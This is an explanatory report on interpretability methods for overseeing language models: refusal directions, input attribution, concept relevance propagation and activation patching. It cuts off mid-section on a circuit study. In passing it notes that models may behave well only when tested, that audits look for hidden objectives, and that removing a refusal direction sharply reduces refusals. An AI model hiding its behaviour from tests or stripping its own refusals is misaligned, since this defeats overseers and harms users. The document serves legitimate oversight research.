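# Knowing where and knowing what: localisation and identification in tools for overseeing AI models

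## The two questions: which parts matter and what they represent

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by testing how it behaves, but tests don't reveal everything about a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that two models can give the same answers by very different computations, and that a model may behave well only in situations that look like a test.

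An oversight tool is any method people use to check what an AI model is doing and why. The tools that go beyond testing produce two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. *Localisation* means showing that a particular input, component or training example makes a causal difference to a behaviour. *Identification* means establishing what a part of the model represents, using evidence that rules out rival descriptions. Someone who cuts a wire and finds that a burglar alarm no longer goes off has localised a cause, but still doesn't know whether current in that wire represents "window open" or "window broken".

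### Inside a language model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately, and some of the model's factual recall seems to happen there. Both parts add their output to a running total:

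*numbers after the layer = numbers before it + attention output + MLP output*

After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one position. A *component* is a part of the network, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron (a single unit whose output is one number). Because the running total is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue. Most experiments on model internals use some version of this method.

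Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers searching for meaning more often study *directions* than single neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across an activation's numbers. If the activation is a vector *h*, the direction is a vector *d* with the same number of entries, scaled to length one. The direction's strength in that activation is the dot product *d·h*, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Subtracting (*d·h*)*d* from *h* removes the direction. Adding a multiple of *d* to *h* is called steering.

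A *feature* is a direction or unit that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the model's own state. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that a feature's strength both predict the presence of a concept and affect the behaviour connected with that concept. They add that many features extracted by automatic methods may not meet the causal requirement.

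### What each claim asserts

A localisation claim is about how much changing one part of a model affects its output, compared with changing other parts. Researchers choose an output measure, such as the share of requests the model refuses, and record how far it moves when they change part *u*. They then change other parts of the same kind, in the same way and by the same amount. The claim is that changing *u* moves the measure more. Kind and amount must match because replacing a whole layer will nearly always do more than replacing one neuron, so comparing the two reveals little.

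The parts can also lie outside the network, in the input or the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts three lines of research into one scheme, in which a function scores each input feature, training example or model component for a given output. The methods in all three also use the same few techniques, the simplest of which is to change or remove something and observe the effect.

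Identification is a different claim, that *u* tracks content *c* and not the other things that usually occur with *c*. To track something is to be strong when it is present and weak when it is absent. This is only correlation, and *u* may correlate just as well with the things that accompany *c*. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. Its activity correlates with all three, so correlation alone can't show which one it represents.

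Philosophers have known this difficulty for decades. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace it to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when its owner sees a dog, and also when the owner sees a horse in bad light. The causal record fits "dog" and "dog or badly lit horse" equally well, and on the second description there was no mistake. The record by itself therefore can't justify the natural judgement that the state represents dogs and that the horse is a mistake. Landau and Keren favour answers in which a state's content depends partly on its function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. If they are right, localisation can help with identification, since it shows where a state has its effects.

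Showing that part of a model affects its output doesn't establish what that part represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. A person can use the map to find their way or to soak up spilled milk. Soaking up milk is a real causal effect, but it doesn't depend on the street layout. Similarly, removing a direction might change a model's output just by garbling the computation.

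### A refusal direction with two descriptions

Suppose a researcher has 100 harmful requests, all about weapons, and 100 harmless requests that don't mention weapons. The model refuses 90% of the harmful ones. The researcher finds a direction that is strong on the harmful requests and weak on the harmless ones. Removing it reduces refusals of the harmful requests to 20%, while removing a random direction at the same layer leaves them at 89%.

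That is a good localisation result, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents "harmful request" or "mentions weapons". Both labels predict the same strength on each of the 200 prompts and the same fall in refusals. No number of additional prompts of the same sort would distinguish the two.

Prompts that fit only one of the descriptions would help. "How do I forge a doctor's prescription?" is harmful but involves no weapon, while "Which museums have medieval swords on display?" mentions a weapon but is harmless. With a few dozen of each, the measurement could come out in four ways.

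| Strength on harmful prompts without weapons | Strength on harmless prompts with weapons | Description that fits |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Harmful request |
| Low | High | Mentions weapons |
| High | High | Either one, or something broader such as "dangerous subject" |
| Low | Low | Only the combination, such as "wants help with a weapon" |

The third row is Fodor's disjunction as a possible lab result. The researcher has to measure the direction's strength and can't rely on refusals alone. The model will probably answer the museum question with or without the direction, so removing it would change nothing under any of the descriptions. Removal is more useful on the prescription prompts, because refusals there should not change if the direction tracks only weapons.

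The direction may represent the refusal itself, something like "about to decline", rather than harm or weapons. The new prompts don't test this explanation. It fits the original data nearly as well, because the model refuses most harmful requests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on real models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, then checked whether the model's activations for each were closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by refusal.

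Each position yielded a direction, and steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two directions. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. Steering along a direction that represents harmfulness should produce "Certainly", whereas steering along one that represents refusal should produce "No". Steering a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers also report that the two directions are close to perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would score 1).

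Even this careful identification remained open to revision. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested another rival explanation, broad moral content, against harm in four models. Refusal depended on harm in one model and correlated with it in another. In a third it was associated with broad moral content, and the result for the fourth was indeterminate. The steering evidence also weakened. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of one Qwen model's replies and 23% of a Llama model's, but in a stricter rerun on the Llama model, with a random direction of matched size as the control, the harm direction flipped none. The strength of an identification claim depends on which rival explanations have been ruled out, and there are always others left to test.

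### Neither, one or both

A researcher can be in any of four positions with respect to a behaviour. Take the refusals again.

- **Neither known.** The researcher knows that the model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and has no idea which part is responsible or what it represents.
- **Only where.** Removing one direction cuts refusals to 20%, but "harmful request" and "mentions weapons" are both still in the running.
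- **Only what.** A direction passes every test for tracking harmful requests, yet removing it leaves refusals at 90%. Baker and colleagues allow for exactly this: an internal state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and go unused.
- **Both.** The direction tracks harm rather than its rivals, and refusals depend on it.

Answering both questions can still leave the explanation incomplete. In the example, one request in five is still refused after the direction has been removed, so something else must be producing those refusals. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that finding a real refusal direction that works does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

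Both kinds of knowledge come in degrees. Localisation is more precise when the evidence picks out a smaller part of the model. One direction at one token position is much more precise than "somewhere in the middle layers". Identification is more precise when tests support a more specific description. "Something to do with safety" excludes very little, while "requests that would injure someone if carried out" excludes requests about weapons in museums and probably requests for forged prescriptions. More precision is not always more useful, however. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) compares descriptions of a model to words in a language. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be precise, but nobody would need it.

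In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how precise this knowledge can get, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They divide a full explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different sub-networks in it that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Each sub-network's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other order, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 places.

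The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid readings of sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, which may be encouraging for language models, since they do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks might mislead, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why. They also suggest that it may not matter, so long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Requiring an explanation to identify the only possible place and content seems too demanding. Experiments can support weaker, comparative claims, such as that one part matters more than others or that it represents one thing rather than another.

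### Where the wording comes from

In this field, the contrast between "where" and "what" goes back to work on image classifiers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) criticises attribution maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, for showing where the important information is but not what the model has picked up there. In one example, a model estimates the ages of three people and all three maps highlight the eyes, but they don't show whether the model responded to large irises, the visible white of the eye or wrinkles. In another, a model correctly labels a bird as a Northern Flicker and the map highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The model may have used the colour, the shape or both. The paper's method, concept relevance propagation,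 draws a separate map for each internal unit and pairs it with example images.

Achtibat and colleagues used "where" to mean a region of a picture. Méloux and colleagues use it to mean a place in the network, and Zhang and colleagues' scheme also allows it to mean training examples. The gap Achtibat and colleagues noticed between knowing where and knowing what exists in all three settings.

### Representations that no human concept fits

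The rival descriptions so far have all been ones people can name. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider cases where the right description isn't available to anyone. In their terms, *designating* a representation means being able to pick it out, by coordinates or by an experimental procedure, while *interpreting* it means stating in human concepts what distinction it encodes. They propose that language models may contain "xeno-representations", which are stable and affect behaviour but match no adequate human concept.

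Part of their case is mathematical. Any property of the model's internal state can be treated as the set of possible states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, then by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many such sets. There are only countably many finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or code, so some properties have no finite description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number *N* of states, but that still gives 2 to the power *N* properties, nearly all of which would need an impractically long description.

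The theorem is sound, but it gives little support to the conclusion. Nearly all of those sets are arbitrary divisions of the space of states, of no use to any model, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves leave it to experiment whether trained models use any that lie beyond human concepts. Also, anything a trained network represents already has a finite description, consisting of the network's weights plus the procedure that picks the representation out. Humans might still lack a concept for it, but counting descriptions can't show whether they do.

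Their other argument is better. Most methods start from a property that a person has named and then look for it inside the model. Such methods can be expected to keep finding familiar concepts, so their success is weak evidence that there is nothing else to find. But Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, such as a direction that makes distant words share some feature of spelling, or a meaningful halfway point between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

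The nearest thing to real evidence comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers extracted concepts from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero that strong players did not already have, then taught them to four top grandmasters. This suggests that a machine can have concepts humans lack, but because the grandmasters learned them, it doesn't show that a machine can have concepts humans *can't* have. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts. If researchers find a unit that correlates with sentiment, giving it a new name helps them remember that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has mapped yet.

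If xeno-representations exist, they limit identification, because tools that put activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders, could at best describe them indirectly. They would not limit localisation in the same way, because a researcher can remove a direction and count the model's refusals without having a name for what the direction represents.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci and colleagues use "experimental identification" to mean being able to locate a representation, reproduce its activation pattern and intervene on it with stable effects. This is much closer to localisation than to identification as defined above. The refusal direction in the invented example could pass all three tests even if the evidence fitted "harmful request" and "mentions weapons" equally well.

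### Four things people want the tools for

*Deception detection* means telling whether a model is misleading someone in a particular exchange. *Auditing* means examining a model for a hidden objective, which is a goal it acquired in training that ordinary use doesn't reveal. The auditor usually starts without knowing what the objective is, or whether there is one. *Debugging* means looking for the cause of a known fault, such as a model's refusal to discuss museum swords. *Repair* means changing the model to remove the fault while leaving everything else the same. In the sword example, the repaired model should still refuse to help build a bomb.

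## Input attribution: which parts of the input matter

Input attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to one output. The parts are tokens for a language model, pixels for an image classifier, and perhaps an applicant's income and debts for a bank's credit model. Someone debugging a language model's refusal to discuss museum swords would probably start with the prompt, to find out whether the word "swords" or something else in it caused the refusal.

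### Gradients and integrated gradients

In a linear model, contributions are easy to work out. If the output is 1.5·x₁ + x₂, then x₁ contributes 1.5 times its value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients like that 1.5, but it does have a gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay put. The simplest attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input:

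*score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ*

According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero, which it often doesn't. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the whole output is due to it.

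Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα*

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

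Integrated gradients has a property called *completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input.

*IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)*

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. But many methods share the property and divide the total differently. SHAP, the best-known rival, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches inputs from baseline to real values one at a time, records each change in output, and averages over all possible orders. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley calculation gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

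### Two functions with the same scores

The models f = x₁·x₂ and g = 1.5·x₁ + x₂ both output 6 at the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, and 0 at a baseline of zero.

For g, the gradients are constant, so the scores are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 1 × 3 = 3. For f, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which grows steadily from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which grows steadily from 0 to 2 and averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 1 × 3 = 3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 and 3 for both models, as does the Shapley calculation.

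The models behave very differently, though. Suppose the output is the strength of a refusal, x₁ measures how much a prompt is about weapons, and x₂ measures how much it asks for instructions. A prompt about museum swords that asks for no instructions has x₂ = 0, so f gives 0 and g gives 3. Someone debugging the refusal needs to know whether the model refuses only the combination, as f does, or also refuses harmless questions about swords, as g does.

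The scores also don't measure the effect of deleting an input. Setting x₁ to zero lowers f by 6, twice x₁'s score. Gradient times input happens to do better here, giving 6 and 6 for f and 3 and 3 for g, but its scores for f add up to 12, while the output is 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that attributions can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that papers rarely state. A high score is a good reason to suspect a token, but localisation in this report's sense also requires changing the token and watching the output.

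### Absence is hard to define for text

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a photograph. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing the list of numbers that represents each token with zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary language models are never trained on such inputs and so never learn to treat them as missing text. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask means "no information here", but most language models have no equivalent.

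*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example in which the token "Columbia" determines the meaning of the text. Integrated gradients obscured this token by putting disproportionate weight on tokens early in the text. The gradients were large near the zero baseline, where the inputs resembled nothing the model had trained on, and they dominated the integral.

Some tests check attribution scores by deleting tokens, using each token's score as the probability of keeping it, and measuring how much the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. A fair test has to keep the same amount of text for each method.

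Methods disagree, which is unsurprising given this many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the two-function example is general. The setup involves a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature moved up or down by at most δ while everything else stayed fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attribution scores.

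The theorem covers every method that is both complete and *linear*. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can take values throughout the δ-neighbourhood and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood.
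- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. Call the first hypothesis the null. Specificity is the chance of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the other is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

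*specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1*

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 6 at the input, the score is 6 whether the curve is rising, flat or falling at the input. Because the curve can take any shape between the two points, any score can occur with any local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Contrary to two common readings, a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

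The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might still work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether each method could tell if increasing an individual feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing nearly everywhere. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The tabular results are harder to dismiss than the image results, because the image features were single pixels and hardly anyone reads a heat map one pixel at a time.

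The theorem leaves several things possible. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer. A user can also always query the model directly. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a 5% change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is much better suited to testing a specific suspicion than to an open-ended search through a long prompt.

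Another way to avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is to give up completeness or linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores parts of a language model by learning which ones to keep on a fixed budget, has neither property. Only comparisons between its scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but that isn't evidence that the method works.

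Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, say it proves that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, but satisfying them doesn't let the user predict what the model would do.

### Correlated inputs

A second impossibility result concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that takes as inputs both an applicant's income and their ratio of debt to income. These are strongly correlated, so a model can predict about equally well by relying on either, and which one it relies on may depend on the random seed used in training.

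They prove that no ranking of such features can be *faithful* (matching the scores in each model), *stable* (the same for every retrained model) and *complete* (deciding every pair without ties) all at once. This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up. In the short proof, one trained model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

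The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that retraining can reverse the order of features, and the evidence for that premise is decent. In Caraker and colleagues' survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features, which brings reversals below 1%.

Retraining a large language model 25 times to explain one refusal is impractical. It is also usually unnecessary, because an overseer wants to know about the one model in use, and a ranking can be faithful to that model. The result matters when someone infers from "this model relied on income" that "income is what matters for this decision".

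### Concept relevance propagation

All the methods described so far score places in the input. Achtibat and colleagues designed concept relevance propagation to show what an image classifier detected in those places. The method sends the attribution through one internal channel at a time. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at every position in the image.

1. Start with the output for one class, such as "dog", and treat it as a quantity of relevance to hand back through the network.
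2. At each unit, divide the relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit holds 9 points of relevance, and two inputs supplied 4 and 2 of its total of 6, they receive 6 and 3 points.
3. At a chosen layer, keep the relevance of one channel, say one that seems to respond to fur, and set the others to zero.
4. Continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where this channel's pattern counted towards "dog", and the sum of the map shows how much it counted.
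5. Search a set of images for those in which the channel was most *relevant* to the class, and crop them to the parts that mattered. A person looks at the crops and decides what the channel represents.

Without step 3, this is an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one version of it equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so the backward pass does not provide a new kind of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise the older method because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. That criticism is fair when the scores are used to support claims about inputs, but some dependence on the internals is desirable when the claims are about what happens inside a network.

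Step 5 collects the images where a channel is most relevant to the prediction, rather than the usual choice of images that activate it most, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. In one network, the images that most activated a certain channel suggested that it detected white strokes. The images where it was most relevant showed written characters, which in several classes, including safes, mops and can openers, were watermarks on the photographs. But the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so the natural label "watermark detector" would have been wrong.

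In the Northern Flicker example from the previous section, the ordinary map pointed to the bird's head. Following channels separately made progress on the "what" question by showing that the dotted texture of the plumage mattered most. But Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" rest on their subjective reading of the example images, and none of the five steps tests a label against a rival. Choosing examples by their relevance to one class also shows only one of the channel's uses, so the researchers found the whiskers only because they searched across classes.

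They also tested whether concept relevance propagation helps people. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. For each of five explanation methods, 25 people saw explanations and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. With concept relevance propagation, people recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it had any and ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it had none. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is about what guessing would give.

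The comparison may be slightly unfair to integrated gradients. With the black baseline often used for images, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black border would score zero however much the model relied on it. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, so their task was much easier than the debugging problem of finding an unknown spurious signal. Participants who saw integrated gradients reported the highest confidence, about 77%, and rated the maps among the clearest. Concept relevance propagation got the lowest rating for clarity.

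### Locating a feature and describing it

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured people's grasp of "where" and "what" separately. They studied two supervised vision models, trained on labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B), and four foundation models, trained for general use (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). They extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. From 559 images they took the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction, ranked by gradient times input.

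For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activated it, nine real images that did the same, and heat maps of where it fired in them. Some participants then clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to fire. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

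The score for a click depends on how the heat at that point ranks among all the pixels. Let *p* be the share of pixels no hotter than the clicked one, and *m* the same share for a pixel of average heat. Then

*score = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)*

An average pixel therefore scores 0.5, which counts as chance, and the hottest pixel scores 1. If *m* is 0.6, a click with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.875.

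Descriptions got two scores. *Plausibility* is how similar a description is to crops of the nine images, taken around the spot where the feature fired most. A version of CLIP, a model that can compare text with pictures, measured this similarity. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and chance is 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Clicking (chance = 50) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
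|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicking and on both measures of description. Performance on tasks such as classification didn't correlate with how understandable a model's features were. Confidence was again a poor guide, since participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement.

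Both answer keys are imperfect. The heat maps come from an attribution method, and when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different one, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, though the ranking stayed broadly the same. CLIP is used to judge the models and is also one of the models tested, but with six other judges ViT-B still scored higher than the foundation models and SigLIP still scored lowest.

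Across the six models, the clicking and plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.84 (p = 0.036). Colin and colleagues conclude that the two tasks measure one stable property and that either "may suffice on its own" in future work. That might turn out to be true for ranking models, but with only six models, the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The table also has a counterexample of sorts, since ViT-B scores almost six points higher than ViT-S on clicking but no higher on plausibility.

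Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that the two abilities go together for individual features, because each of the six points is a median over hundreds of features. The medians could rise and fall together from model to model even if, within every model, the features that people located best were the ones they described worst. Colin and colleagues note that a feature can fire in a predictable place "yet defy verbal description", and they show examples of all four combinations, including features that people could locate but not name accurately.

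Their data also suggest why the averages move together. Models whose features fire in small regions scored higher on both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for plausibility. A compact feature is easier to point to and gives people something definite to describe. That common cause would make the two scores correlate even if the tasks test different skills. An auditor deals with particular features, and may be able to predict where one will fire without being able to describe it accurately.

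## Circuit analysis: which components carry a behaviour

Circuit analysis looks for the parts of the network that turn input tokens into a particular behaviour. Scores for input tokens don't show this internal processing. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Researchers find circuits mainly by *activation patching*, in which they replace a component's activation with one from another run and measure how the output changes.

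### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with prompts about landmarks. A researcher might want to know which components handle the landmark in the prompt "The Colosseum is in".

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations. The model favours "Rome".
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it "The Louvre is in". Now it favours "Paris".
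3. **Patched run.** Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome", then repeat for the other components.

The usual measure is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and here the difference is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts every component on the same scale:

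*effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 in the patched run, the effect is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so the patch has restored 80% of the gap. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a patched value of 3.4 would give 1.1.

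A late component with an effect of 0.8 may only be passing on what earlier components computed, because in the clean run it received clean input from everything before it. The effects of several components can easily add up to more than 1, so an effect of 0.8 doesn't mean that the component produces 80% of the behaviour.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different answers. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A *and* B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only A *or* B, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, while corrupting A alone does nothing. A patch can therefore leave the output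 unchanged even when the patched component holds half of the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, goes too far in stating that if a patch from the source run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

Patching gives some information about content, depending on the pair of prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark. Swapping in the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language, and changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A large effect means that the activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and matters to the answer. But the Colosseum and the Louvre differ in city, country and name, among other things, so the activation could carry any of these. If patching the activation from the Colosseum prompt into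 a prompt about the Uffizi changed the answer from Florence to Rome, the activation would have to hold more than "Italy", since both landmarks are in Italy.

The choice of measure also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a subject's name looked more important when researchers measured the probability of the answer than when they measured the logit difference.

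### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small assigns the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

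To make the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones and kept the rest. They then used path patching, a finer version of the method that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the final output. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose replacement greatly reduced the logit difference.

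Patching showed only that the model's preference for "Mary" depends heavily on these heads' direct contributions. Wang and colleagues called them *name movers*, meaning that each head looks at a name in the text and copies it to the output. The evidence for this came from other tests, because patching would have given the same result if an earlier component had already chosen "Mary" and these heads just amplified the choice.

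- **Where the heads look.** An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave "Mary" an average share of 0.59.
- **Whether their output follows their attention.** The more a head attended to either name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.
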